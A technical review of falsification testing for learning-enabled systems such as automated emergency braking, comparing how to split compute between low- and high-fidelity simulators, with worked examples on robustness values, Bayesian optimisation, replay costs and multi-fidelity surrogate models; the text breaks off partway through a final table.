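# Adaptive choice of simulator fidelity when searching for failures in learning-enabled systems

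## What falsification is and why it uses simulators of different fidelity

Falsification is a testing method in which engineers search, usually in simulation, for a situation that makes a system violate a stated safety requirement. These systems combine software with physical machinery, as cars, aircraft and robots do, and many now contain parts learned from data, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images. The system under test is the controller or driving stack whose failures the engineers want to find, including its learned parts. A scenario is one set of input values for a simulator, such as the car's speed, a pedestrian's walking speed and the noise on a sensor. A counterexample is a scenario in which a simulator shows the system violating the requirement.

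*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes falsification from two more demanding tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Falsification needs to find only one disturbance x whose resulting trajectory f(x) violates the requirement. It therefore gives no failure rate, and a search that finds no failure does not prove the system safe, though confidence rises with further sampling. Formal verification can prove safety, but it must cover every possible execution and often cannot handle large systems.

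### The robustness value

If failures are rare and each run is graded only as a pass or fail, random sampling can return thousands of passes with no hint of where to look next. Engineers therefore grade each run with a robustness value, a number that measures by how much the run satisfies the requirement. A negative value means the run violates it. They usually write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time ("always", "eventually", "until"), which includes rules for computing the robustness value from a simulated run.

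Falsification then becomes a minimisation problem. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, write it as

argmin over e of ρ(ξ(e)),

where e is the scenario, ξ(e) the trajectory that the simulator produces from it, and ρ the robustness value. Any scenario with ρ below zero is a counterexample, and a lower value means a more severe failure.

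Automatic emergency braking makes a convenient example. In the version that Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, use, a car drives along a straight road and a pedestrian crosses in front of it. Three numbers fix the scenario: the car's target speed, the distance between them that sets the pedestrian walking, and the pedestrian's speed. Take a requirement with two conditions joined by "and": throughout the run the car stays more than 1 metre from the pedestrian, and the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) stays above 0.5 seconds. "Always" picks out the worst moment of the run, and "and" picks out the smaller margin, so

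ρ = min( min over t of [distance(t) − 1], min over t of [time to collision(t) − 0.5] ).

Suppose that in one run the car comes no closer than 3.0 metres to the pedestrian and the time to collision never drops below 0.9 seconds. The margins are 2.0 and 0.4, so ρ, the smaller of the two, is 0.4. In a second run the car goes faster, and the pedestrian only just clears the lane. The closest approach is 1.6 metres and the shortest time to collision is 0.4 seconds, which gives margins of 0.6 and −0.1. Now ρ is −0.1, so the search has found a counterexample, even though the distance condition held throughout.

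When a requirement joins its conditions with "or", the larger margin counts instead. Sorokin and colleagues apply such a requirement to this scenario. They record a failure when the distance falls below 1 while the car is still moving, so a car that has stopped close to the pedestrian passes.

The robustness value is a useful guide for the search, but it has drawbacks. The minimum switches abruptly from one condition to the other, which leaves kinks in the function that the search is trying to descend. It also compares quantities with different units. Measuring the distance above in centimetres instead of metres makes the distance margin a hundred times larger, which changes the condition that sets the minimum in many runs. Corso and colleagues note that variables of large magnitude can dominate for this reason, and that rescaling them requires a range that the tester may not know beforehand.

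### What a learned component adds

An engineer can use speed and friction to estimate when a brake that triggers at a fixed distance will fail. No comparable formula exists for a brake that depends on a neural network. Corso and colleagues point out that engineers can verify small networks by analysing their weights, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. The tester therefore treats a system containing such a network as a black box, supplying inputs and observing the outputs.

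The number of possible inputs is also a difficulty. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, studied an emergency brake that uses radar up to 30 metres and, beyond that, a camera with an image classifier. Its inputs were an initial speed of up to 40 miles per hour, an initial distance of up to 60 metres, and every colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels, of which there are 256 to the power of 1,800,000. They reduced the pictures to a single road scene in which they varied only the sideways position of the car ahead, its distance from the camera, and the brightness.

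Even in that small space, the errors occurred in unexpected places. AlexNet, one of the two classifiers that Dreossi and colleagues tested, tended to recognise a car in either lane but miss one in the middle of the road. Inception-v3 made fewer mistakes overall, but one was an isolated miss surrounded by correct answers. Such errors can sharply change the robustness value. With AlexNet in the loop, an initial speed of 31 miles per hour and a distance of 56 metres, the value was −24.38 when the car was in the middle of the picture and 12.41 when they moved it to one side and changed nothing else. Jumps like this are a problem for a search that relies on nearby scenarios having similar values.

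Many perception errors are harmless. Inception-v3's isolated misclassification occurred at a distance of 4.88 metres, where braking does not depend on the camera, so it did not affect the outcome. A tester examining only the classifier would have recorded a fault. Testers can determine whether an error matters only by running perception, controller and vehicle together, and these runs make testing computationally demanding. Failures may also be very rare, since engineers often apply these methods to mature systems late in development.

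Dreossi and colleagues reduced the work by simulating the vehicle twice without the real classifier, once with a substitute that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. Where the vehicle passes with the first and fails with the second, the outcome can depend on perception, so they analyzed only that region of speeds and distances with real pictures. The version with perfect perception is in effect a fast simulator because it leaves out the most computationally intensive part of the model, but it cannot show any failure that begins with a misread image.

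### Kinds of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the sensing, dynamics and surroundings of the system it simulates. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes the same property inversely, as how much the system model and its assumptions are simplified.

A low-fidelity simulator can leave out much of what a high-fidelity one models. To test emergency braking, Sorokin and colleagues paired the high-fidelity simulator CARLA with a simpler one. CARLA generates laser-scanner readings for the driving stack to interpret and moves the car by rigid-body physics. The low-fidelity simulator gives the stack the true positions of obstacles and moves the car by a "bicycle model", which reduces it to two wheels and ignores most of the forces. Its tests ran 1.8 times faster. For a second driving stack, they paired BeamNG.tech, which models deformable vehicles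 in photorealistic surroundings, with CommonRoad, a lightweight two-dimensional simulator whose tests ran 4 times faster. These figures are cost ratios, the running time of one high-fidelity test divided by that of one low-fidelity test.

Shahrooei and colleagues distinguish model fidelity (the equations and how the computer solves them), sensor fidelity and environment fidelity, and their experiments change several things at once. In a motorway scenario, the low-fidelity simulator updates at a frequency of 11 instead of 15, has 23 cars on the road instead of 25, and adds noise to the position and speed sensors. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the low-fidelity version uses a cruder method of solving the equations of motion, reduces the precision of the sensors from eight digits to two, and halves the force on the cart. In their roundabout scenario, the levels differ only in how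 the other drivers behave, including how soon they change lane and how polite they are. This is a loose use of "fidelity", because the two versions contain different traffic rather than finer and coarser approximations of the same traffic, and the "high-fidelity" version is the one on which the researchers trained the controller.

Fidelity is therefore a combination of settings, and these combinations may not fall on a single scale. One simulator might have photorealistic cameras and a crude tyre model, while another has perfect perception and a detailed model of grip. The first is more faithful for a car that fails by overlooking pedestrians, and the second for a car that sees the pedestrian and then skids. *SAVME* (2023) notes that the settings that matter for an accurate safety assessment depend on the system under test. Numbering simulators from low to high fidelity ranks them fairly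 reliably by how much computation they need, but accuracy may not follow the same order, so it needs checking for each system and each requirement.

From here on, a confirmed failure means a counterexample that also occurs in the high-fidelity simulator. That simulator is only a reference, since the real vehicle may behave differently from both simulators.

### Four joint outcomes

Run the same scenario in a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity simulator and there are four possible pairs of verdicts.

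| Low-fidelity verdict | High-fidelity verdict | Joint outcome | Consequence for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | both pass | the cheap run was enough |
| fail | fail | both fail | the cheap run found the failure; one expensive run confirms it |
| fail | pass | false alarm | an expensive run goes on a failure that is not there, and the search lingers nearby |
| pass | fail | missed failure | the search discards a real failure |

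Checking counterexamples in the high-fidelity simulator at least exposes false alarms. Suppose one high-fidelity run takes as much computing as ten low-fidelity runs, and half of the low-fidelity counterexamples are false. Each confirmed failure then takes two high-fidelity checks on average, or as much computing as twenty low-fidelity runs, before counting the runs that found the candidates. Misleading low-fidelity values also harm the search by drawing it towards a region where the high-fidelity simulator shows no failure.

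When the low-fidelity simulator misses a failure, the scenario passes, so nothing prompts a second check, and a search guided by low robustness values moves elsewhere. Sorokin and colleagues treat missed failures as the more serious kind of disagreement between simulators, and these were also much more frequent in their paired runs. More low-fidelity runs will not solve the problem, because a simulator that leaves out perception altogether, for example, cannot produce perception failures however many times it is run.

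Two simulators can also agree on the verdict but differ in ways that affect the search. If a scenario passes with a value of 0.2 in one simulator and 6 in the other, the table counts it as "both pass", but the search would try neighbouring scenarios after the first value and move elsewhere after the second. A method that mixes values from the two simulators without allowing for this difference can rank candidates wrongly even when every verdict is right.

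### Bayesian optimisation with one simulator

Sorokin and colleagues report that each run of their high-fidelity simulators takes from tens of seconds to several minutes, so it is worth choosing each run carefully. Bayesian optimisation chooses the next run using a surrogate model, a statistical model fitted to past runs that predicts a simulator's result without running it. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2025) gives the following procedure for a single simulator.

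1. Run a few random scenarios and compute their robustness values. If one is below zero, stop.
2. Fit the surrogate model to all the runs so far.
3. Read off, for each candidate scenario, the predicted value and the uncertainty of the prediction.
4. Score the candidates with a formula called the acquisition function, and run the best one in the simulator.
5. If its value is below zero, the search has succeeded. Otherwise add the run to the record and go back to step 2, until the allowance of runs is gone.

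Shahrooei and colleagues carry on after a success, since they want to collect many counterexamples.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown robustness values at any finite set of scenarios as jointly normally distributed, with a correlation that depends on how similar the scenarios are. A function called the kernel states that similarity. If y lists the observed values, K the kernel values between past scenarios, k those between a new scenario e and the past ones, and σ² the noise in the observations, then the prediction at e has

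mean = k (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y and variance = k(e, e) − k (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and kᵀ is k written as a column.

With a single past run, no noise and a kernel scaled so that k(e, e) is 1, the calculation can be done by hand. Suppose the past run has a robustness value of 2 and its similarity to the new scenario is r. The mean is then 2r and the variance is 1 − r². A close neighbour with r = 0.9 has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.44, so it will very probably pass. A distant scenario with r = 0.1 has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.99, so the prediction is almost as uncertain as it would be with no data. Far from all data, the mean returns to zero, which in falsification is the border between passing and failing.

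The acquisition function turns the two numbers into one score. A common choice, the lower confidence bound, subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, and the search runs the scenario with the lowest score. With a multiple of 2, the close neighbour scores about 0.93 and the distant scenario about −1.79, so the search runs the distant one. If the past run were instead a counterexample with a value of −2, and the search continued after finding it, the neighbour would score about −2.67 and the distant scenario about −2.19, so the search would run the neighbour. Raising the multiple to 3 would change these scores to about −3.11 and −3.18, and the search would run the distant scenario. Ramezani and colleagues explain that a search gets stuck in a local minimum if it focuses too much on the best region so far, and never follows up what it has found if it focuses too much on the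 unknown. Other acquisition functions use the probability of improving on the best value, the expected size of the improvement, or the information that a run should give about where the minimum lies.

Ramezani and colleagues observe that some robustness functions are constant over large regions or jump, and that standard Bayesian optimisation has difficulty learning anything credible from them. Learned components can produce such functions. In the braking example, a sideways shift in the picture took the value from −24.38 to 12.41, and a smooth kernel fitted across that jump will predict intermediate values that occur on neither side. Ramezani and colleagues got better results on hard benchmark problems by fitting local models in a small region around the best scenario so far, and growing or shrinking that region during the search. High dimension is another obstacle, and they put the practical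 limit of one standard variant at about ten parameters.

### The allocation problem

With one simulator, the only decision is which scenarios to run. Adding a second simulator of different fidelity means also deciding which simulator to use for each scenario. The two decisions interact, because a scenario worth running at low fidelity may not justify the extra computation of a high-fidelity run.

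Suppose there are q simulators whose runs use λ₁ < λ₂ < … < λ_q units of compute, with the last as the reference, and let B be the compute budget. At each step the search chooses a scenario e and a simulator i, uses λᵢ of the budget, and observes the robustness value that simulator i gives for e. It must stop before its total compute exceeds B. The aim is to confirm as many failures as possible within the budget, or to reach the first confirmed failure using as little compute as possible. The runs used to confirm failures also count toward B. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) cites work that also treats trials of the real system as another fidelity with its own cost. It also notes that such methods assume somebody has already decided which parameters describe a scenario.

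A fixed schedule divides the runs among the simulators before the search begins and does not change with the results. Adaptive allocation chooses the simulator for each run during the search, based on the scenario or the results so far. The possible gain depends partly on how much faster the low-fidelity simulator is. In three hours of emergency-braking tests, Sorokin and colleagues ran an average of 360 scenarios with the high-fidelity simulator alone and 663 with the low-fidelity one alone, so no division of that time between the two could have doubled the number of runs the high-fidelity simulator allowed. The gain also depends on how well a low-fidelity result predicts the high-fidelity one for a given scenario. This is unknown at the start, and the direct way to find out is to run the scenario in both simulators, which takes the time of both runs.

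## Budgets fixed before the search begins

The simplest fixed schedule is to use only the high-fidelity simulator. In search-then-replay, the tester looks for failures in the low-fidelity simulator, then reruns each one in the high-fidelity simulator. A tester can also mix the two throughout, for example with nine low-fidelity runs to every high-fidelity run, or choose the simulator at random before each run, with fixed probabilities. Researchers have also used this random rule as a comparison for adaptive methods. The tester can guess the proportion or calculate it from a pilot study that runs a small set of scenarios in both simulators.

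### What one confirmed failure costs

Let c_L and c_H be the compute needed for one low-fidelity and one high-fidelity run. Suppose a share p of all scenarios fail in the high-fidelity simulator. The low-fidelity simulator flags a share s of these failures, and a share v of all the scenarios it flags also fail in the high-fidelity simulator. Testing random scenarios in the high-fidelity simulator alone takes an average of 1/p runs, or c_H/p of compute, to find each failure.

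With search-then-replay, N random low-fidelity runs cost N·c_L. About N·p of these scenarios really fail, and the low-fidelity simulator flags N·p·s of them. Since real failures make up only a share v of the flags, the tester has N·p·s/v flags to replay, each at a cost of c_H. Dividing the total cost by the N·p·s confirmed failures gives

cost per confirmed failure = c_L/(p·s) + c_H/v.

The term c_L/(p·s) is the budget used to find one real failure in the low-fidelity simulator. The term c_H/v is the budget used to replay that failure and the false alarms that accompany it. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 random scenarios with p = 0.05, c_H = 10 and c_L = 1.

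| | s = 0.8, v = 0.5 | s = 0.2, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures among the scenarios | 50 | 50 |
| Real failures flagged | 40 | 10 |
| False alarms | 40 | 90 |
| Cost of low-fidelity runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of replays | 800 | 1,000 |
| Cost per confirmed failure | 45 | 200 |

High-fidelity testing alone uses 10/0.05 = 200 units of the budget per failure. The better low-fidelity simulator in the table reduces this to 45, and the worse one does not reduce it.

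Comparing the two costs shows that search-then-replay is cheaper when

c_L/(c_H·s) + p/v < 1.

So v must be larger than p, which means a flagged scenario must be more likely to fail than a random one, and s must be larger than c_L/c_H. The condition on s is hard to meet when the simulators run at similar speeds. In the emergency-braking tests of Sorokin and colleagues, the high-fidelity simulator took 1.8 times as long as the low-fidelity one, so the low-fidelity simulator would have to flag more than 56% of the real failures, even with no false alarms. For their other pair of simulators, the ratio was 4 and the threshold is 25%.

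Rarer failures lower v, because there are fewer real failures but about as many false alarms. In the better case above, the low-fidelity simulator wrongly flags about 4.2% of safe scenarios. If p drops from 0.05 to 0.005 and nothing else about the simulator changes, v drops from 0.5 to about 0.09. The saving nevertheless grows from a factor of 4.4 to 5.5, because search-then-replay takes about 365 units of compute per failure, while high-fidelity testing alone takes 2,000.

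The formula assumes random scenarios. A guided search finds failures more often in either simulator. It also changes v, because a search for low robustness values tends to select scenarios where the low-fidelity simulator underestimates robustness. Shahrooei and colleagues measured v for guided searches and called it "reliability percent". It was about 26% higher for their adaptive method than for searches confined to the lower-fidelity simulators on the pole-balancing task, and about 12% higher on the motorway. Part of this advantage is automatic, because a counterexample from the high-fidelity simulator needs no confirmation.

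The tester can estimate v from the replays without using more of the budget, but estimating s takes high-fidelity runs on scenarios that have not been flagged. With p = 0.05, running a hundred random scenarios uses 1,000 units of budget and yields about five failures, too few to tell s = 0.8 from s = 0.5. At 45 units per confirmed failure, the same budget would have confirmed 22 failures.

### Starting the expensive search from a cheap failure

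Plain replay discards a candidate that narrowly passes in the high-fidelity simulator, even if a slightly different scenario would fail. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) uses such candidates as starting points. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement-learning agent chooses the disturbances at every time step, such as a pedestrian's acceleration and the sensor noise. Its reward is higher for likelier disturbances, with an infinite penalty if the run ends without a failure, so it learns to cause failures that could plausibly happen. The order of the procedure is fixed, but the number of steps in each simulator depends on when failures appear.

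1. Train the agent in the low-fidelity simulator until it causes a collision.
2. Apply the same disturbances in the high-fidelity simulator to obtain a "demonstration", a recorded run to learn from.
3. Start high-fidelity runs ten steps before the end of the demonstration and train the agent to cause a collision from there.
4. Each time a batch of runs contains a failure, move the starting point four steps earlier, until the agent can cause a failure from the beginning.
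5. If a starting point yields no failure within a set amount of training, move it back anyway. After five such moves in a row, reject the candidate as a false alarm and take another.

Steps 3 and 4 are the backward algorithm, which other researchers had developed for video games with rare rewards. The agent's choices are partly random during training, so it can leave the demonstration and find a nearby failure. Rejecting a false alarm often takes little computation, since the early runs cover only the last moments of the scenario.

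Koren and colleagues tested this on a car that approaches a crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second while a pedestrian crosses. In each test, they made the low-fidelity simulator differ from the high-fidelity one in a different way. The table gives the number of simulation steps until the first failure. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the ratio of compute per high-fidelity step to compute per low-fidelity step above which the procedure with a new agent saves compute overall.

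| What the low-fidelity simulator changes | Low-fidelity steps | High-fidelity steps, new agent | High-fidelity steps, agent reused from low fidelity | High-fidelity search alone | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time step of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 44,800 | 1.0 |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 46,800 | 1.7 |
| Tracking filter switched off | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 44,800 | 4.3 |
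| No simulated laser scanner | 100,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 135,000 | 0.8 |

Koren and colleagues count only high-fidelity steps when they report their savings, and the new agent needed between 4.7% and 44.1% as many of these as the baseline. Counting the low-fidelity steps changes the result most for the tracking filter. If a high-fidelity step takes ten times as much compute as a low-fidelity one, the total equals 29,800 high-fidelity steps, a saving of a third instead of the reported 58.5%. If it takes only 1.8 times as much, the procedure would use nearly twice as much compute as searching in high fidelity from the start.

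They also tried DriveSim, an industrial simulator from NVIDIA. After 265,450 steps in their own simple simulator, the procedure found a failure in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took ten hours to run. At that pace, a typical baseline's 44,800 steps would take about 110 hours, but they did not run a baseline in DriveSim, so the actual time saved is unknown.

The study reports one figure per method with no repeats, although reinforcement learning varies from run to run. It also does not compare the method with plain replay of many low-fidelity failures, so it does not show how much the backward training adds. Reusing the low-fidelity agent was faster in every case in the table, but in other cases the reused agent never found a failure and a new agent did. The driving system was a modified version of the intelligent driver model, a formula for following the vehicle ahead, and had no learned component.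 A neural network with isolated errors might have fewer neighbouring failures to find.

Koren and colleagues acknowledge that some high-fidelity failures may have no close low-fidelity counterpart and can be harder to find when the search starts from low-fidelity failures. They consider this acceptable when the aim is to find one likely and instructive failure, but potentially a critical flaw when the aim is to estimate the probability of failure.

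### Calculating the proportion from a pilot study

For a fixed mixture, the best-known formula comes from the problem of estimating an average. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2016), in *Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation*, wanted the mean output of an expensive model over random inputs. In the two-model case, their method runs m_H inputs through both models and further inputs through the cheap one only, for a total of m_L cheap runs. The estimate is

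mean of m_H expensive runs + α · (mean of all m_L cheap runs − mean of the m_H cheap runs on shared inputs).

The bracket corrects for shared inputs that are unrepresentative. If those inputs give unusually high outputs in the low-fidelity model, they probably do so in the high-fidelity one too, so the bracket lowers the estimate. The bracket is zero on average, so an inaccurate low-fidelity model does not bias the result.

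With the best weight α, the variance of the estimate is

σ² · [ (1 − ρ²)/m_H + ρ²/m_L ],

where σ² is the variance of the expensive model's output and ρ is the correlation between the two outputs (falsification papers use the same letter for the robustness value). Minimising this for a fixed budget c_H·m_H + c_L·m_L gives

m_L/m_H = √( c_H·ρ² / (c_L·(1 − ρ²)) ).

Suppose a high-fidelity run uses 10 times as much of the budget as a low-fidelity run, and the two simulators' outputs have a correlation of 0.9. The allocation is then √(10 · 0.81/0.19), or about 6.5 low-fidelity runs per high-fidelity run. A budget equivalent to 1,000 low-fidelity runs covers about 60 high-fidelity and 395 low-fidelity runs. The resulting variance is 52% of the variance from using the whole budget for 100 high-fidelity runs.

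A low-fidelity model is worth including only if its output correlates strongly enough with that of the high-fidelity model. By the condition that Peherstorfer and colleagues derive, the correlation must exceed about 0.57 if the low-fidelity model runs 10 times as fast, 0.80 if it runs 4 times as fast and 0.96 if it runs 1.8 times as fast. Their examples were far more favourable than most pairs of driving simulators. For the bending of a damaged plate, the high-fidelity model took 0.41 seconds and the fastest substitute 1.5 microseconds, with a correlation of 0.998. In such conditions they obtained speedups of several orders of magnitude.

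*Sim2Val* (2025) applies the same kind of correction, with real driving as the high-fidelity source and a simulator reconstructed from recorded drives as the lower-fidelity one. For the closest distance to other objects at intersections, 138 real samples plus simulation gave a confidence interval as narrow as 807 real samples alone would have given. The correlation between the real and simulated values was 0.995.

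A tester has to estimate ρ from paired runs. Peherstorfer and colleagues used 100 pairs for the plate and argue that a small number is typically enough, because the ratio changes smoothly with the correlation. Stanley, Coons and colleagues (2026) are less confident in *Sample correlation adjustments for robust Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo under limited pilot sampling*, because expensive models often allow only 5 to 20 pairs. They attribute about 74% of the variation in the resulting loss of precision to the estimated correlation.

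A rough calculation gives some support to both sides. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the outputs are normally distributed, ten pairs will usually give an estimate between 0.62 and 0.98. If a high-fidelity run takes ten times as much compute as a low-fidelity run, the tester could then choose from 2.5 to 14 low-fidelity runs per high-fidelity run. Provided α is right, the variance at either extreme would be 60% to 64% of that from high-fidelity runs alone, compared with 52% at the optimum. Errors in α would increase the variance further, and robustness values that jump are not normally distributed, so a learned system may need a larger pilot.

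More elaborate allocation formulas do not solve the problem. In simulated trials, Stanley and colleagues found that the simple formula did better than more flexible ones when there were several models that needed little compute and fewer than about ten pilot samples. The flexible formulas fitted chance patterns in the pilot data and could understate their own variance by a factor of ten.

The pilot also uses compute. If a high-fidelity run takes 10 times the compute of a low-fidelity run, twenty pairs use as much as 220 low-fidelity runs, more than a fifth of a budget of 1,000. *Automated Model Tuning for Multifidelity Uncertainty Propagation in Trajectory Simulation* (2025) distinguishes an "offline" pilot, which researchers leave out of the budget, from one whose samples they reuse and whose compute they count. Reporting an offline pilot this way understates the compute a method needs,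 unless the paired runs already exist for another reason. *Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimator for High-Dimensional Quantities of Interest* (2026) counts the pilot against the total budget even when it shows that the low-fidelity model doesn't help and the rest of the budget goes to the high-fidelity one. *Optimally balancing exploration and exploitation to automate multi-fidelity statistical estimation* (2025) optimises the split between pilot and estimation.

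*A Multifidelity Monte Carlo Method for Realistic Computational Budgets* (2022) points out that the closed-form solution breaks down when each model run uses a large share of the budget. In the example above, the solution allocates 0.9 high-fidelity runs from a budget of 15, which rounds down to zero, although that budget would cover one high-fidelity run and five low-fidelity ones.

The cost ratio in the formulas here must be the ratio of running times alone, because s, v and ρ already account for accuracy. Shahrooei and colleagues ran ten identical experiments at each fidelity and multiplied the ratio of running times by the similarity of the trajectories, so their figure of 20.81 for the pole-balancing task combines running time with accuracy.

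### Why the best ratio for an average can be wrong for a search

The correlation ρ can be high even when the low-fidelity simulator misses every failure, because it measures agreement over all scenarios and most scenarios pass. For example, if 95% of scenarios pass with robustness values spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the low-fidelity simulator reproduces those values exactly but gives +1 for the other 5%, which fail with a value of −1, the correlation is still 0.99. If a high-fidelity run takes 10 times as much compute as a low-fidelity run, the formula then gives about 23 low-fidelity runs per high-fidelity run, and none of those low-fidelity runs can reveal a failure.

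The formula can also undervalue a useful simulator. If the better simulator from the cost table, with p = 0.05, s = 0.8 and v = 0.5, is used to estimate the failure rate, each output is either pass or fail, and its verdicts have a correlation of 0.61 with the high-fidelity verdicts. The optimal mixture then reduces the variance of the estimated rate by less than 3%. In a search, the same simulator reduces the simulation effort per confirmed failure by a factor of 4.4. The benefits differ because an unbiased average of this kind needs high-fidelity runs on random scenarios, 95% of which pass, whereas a search can save those runs for flagged scenarios, half of which fail.

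Importance sampling, a statistical method, comes closer to what a failure search needs. In the version that *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) describes, the tester runs the low-fidelity model many times, fits a probability distribution to the inputs that fail in it, and draws inputs for the high-fidelity runs from that distribution. Weighting each result by how likely its input was under the original distribution, relative to the fitted one, gives an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, as long as the fitted distribution leaves some chance of drawing every possible input. That condition also helps with missed failures, because it leaves some chance, though perhaps a remote one, of a high-fidelity run on an input that does not fail in the low-fidelity model.

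### Predictable cost and uncorrected errors

Fixed schedules are easy to program and repeat, and they suit parallel computing. With a hundred machines, the 1,000 low-fidelity runs in the cost table take ten rounds and the 80 replays take one, so the work finishes in 20 units of time. A search that waits for each result before choosing the next run would take 1,800 units, although some adaptive methods can choose runs in batches. The tester also knows in advance the total computing time for a high-fidelity-only schedule or a fixed mixture. The computing time for search-then-replay depends on the number of flags, so a firm budget requires a limit on replays.

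A budget fixed in advance also leaves mistakes uncorrected. Suppose that 40 of the 50 real failures in the cost table are braking failures and ten are perception failures, and that the low-fidelity simulator flags all the braking failures but none of the perception failures. The overall s is still 0.8 and each confirmed failure still costs 45, but search-then-replay will never find a perception failure. Reserving a fixed share of high-fidelity runs for random scenarios would help, but a hundred such runs would cost 1,000 and find one perception failure on average.

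A fixed schedule also treats every flag alike. Suppose 40 of the 80 flags lie in a region where 36 are real, and the other 40 lie in a region where only 4 are. A tester who knew this could replay only the flags in the reliable region and use about 39 units of budget per confirmed failure instead of 45. The saving is modest because the low-fidelity runs use more than half of the total budget. An adaptive rule would also first have to spend some replays learning which region is which. It could save more by also moving the low-fidelity search towards the reliable region.

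Measuring the value of such adjustments requires a comparison with a good fixed schedule, but Shahrooei and colleagues had no fixed mixture among their baselines. On the motorway, their two-simulator adaptive search made 10.6% of its runs in the high-fidelity simulator. Comparing this with a search that used the same surrogate model and assigned the same 10.6% in advance would have shown how much of the saving came from having a second simulator and how much from choosing between the two during the search.

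## Predicting the expensive simulator's result from the cheap one's

A tester who replays every flagged scenario uses only whether each low-fidelity run passed or failed, but the robustness value contains more information. A scenario that scores −3 in the low-fidelity simulator is probably a better candidate than one that scores −0.1, and one that scores 0.2 may be worth a high-fidelity run if the low-fidelity simulator tends to overestimate robustness. To use this information, a search needs a surrogate model that combines results from both simulators to predict a scenario's high-fidelity robustness value, with an estimate of the uncertainty.

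### The autoregressive model

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, proposed a way to combine a few runs of an expensive program with many runs of a simpler approximation, and tried it on two versions of an oil reservoir simulator. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, applied it to robustness values. For two simulators the model is

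ρ_H(e) = η · ρ_L(e) + g(e),

where ρ_L(e) and ρ_H(e) are the low-fidelity and high-fidelity robustness values of scenario e, η is a constant, and g is a gap function that covers whatever the scaled low-fidelity value leaves out. Both ρ_L and g are Gaussian processes, with kernels k_L and k_g, and they are independent of each other. The name "autoregressive" comes from time series, where a similar equation expresses each value through the previous one.

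The covariances between any two scenarios e and e′ follow from the equation:

- two low-fidelity values: k_L(e, e′)
- one low-fidelity and one high-fidelity value: η · k_L(e, e′)
- two high-fidelity values: η² · k_L(e, e′) + k_g(e, e′)

The mixed covariance has no gap term because the gap is independent of the low-fidelity value. With these entries in the kernel matrix K, the mean and variance formulas for a single-simulator Gaussian process also work for two simulators. Every run in either simulator changes the prediction for the other.

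A constant η means that each unit of low-fidelity robustness contributes the same amount to the high-fidelity prediction at every input. *Recursive co-kriging model for Design of Computer experiments* (2012) instead lets η vary with the input. Assuming that the gap is independent is stronger, because it requires the low-fidelity simulator's remaining error to be unrelated to the value it returns. A vehicle model that ignores most tyre forces probably violates this assumption, since it will be most wrong in hard braking and swerving, where robustness is low.

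The kernels add an assumption of smoothness. In their 2024 experiments, Shahrooei and colleagues used the radial basis function kernel for both parts, which makes the correlation between two scenarios fall smoothly as the distance between them grows. Kennedy and O'Hagan's framework also treats each simulator as deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. *Multilevel Emulation for Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) extends this kind of model to simulators with random outputs, which are usual when traffic or sensor noise varies between runs.

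The tester estimates η and the kernel settings from the runs, by maximum likelihood or Bayesian inference. Estimation is simplest when the data are nested, meaning that every scenario with a high-fidelity run also has a low-fidelity one. For any value of η, subtracting η · ρ_L(e) from ρ_H(e) then gives the gap at that scenario directly. The model does not strictly require nesting, and the extra runs take substantial time when the simulators are close in speed. In the emergency-braking tests of Sorokin and colleagues, a high-fidelity run took 1.8 times as long as a low-fidelity one, so each added low-fidelity run would take more than half as long as the high-fidelity run it accompanies.

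An estimate of η from only a few pairs is uncertain. If the true η is 0.8, the low-fidelity values have variance 1, and the gaps have variance 0.36 and are unrelated across scenarios, then ten pairs give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.6/√10, or 0.19. The estimate could easily be 0.5 or 1.1.

### A prediction worked by hand

In an example with a single scenario, the prior means are 0 and both simulators' values have a variance of 1. η is 0.8 and the gap variance is 0.36, which is consistent with those variances because 0.8² · 1 + 0.36 = 1. Before any run, the probability of a high-fidelity failure is 0.50.

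The low-fidelity simulator now returns −1. The predicted high-fidelity value has a mean of 0.8 · (−1) = −0.8. Only the gap remains unknown, so the variance is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.6. Zero lies 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of failure is about 0.91.

With η = 0.3 and a gap variance of 0.91, the total variance is again 1, but the same result of −1 gives a mean of only −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.95. The probability of failure rises to about 0.62, so the tester has learned little from the low-fidelity run.

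A prior mean of 0 gives failure a probability of 0.5, which is too high for a mature driving system. If both simulators instead have a prior mean of 2, the probability of failure starts at about 0.02. The table gives the results for both priors.

| | η = 0.8, gap variance 0.36 | η = 0.3, gap variance 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mean 0, no runs | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prior mean 0, low-fidelity result −1 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
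| Prior mean 0, low-fidelity result +1 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
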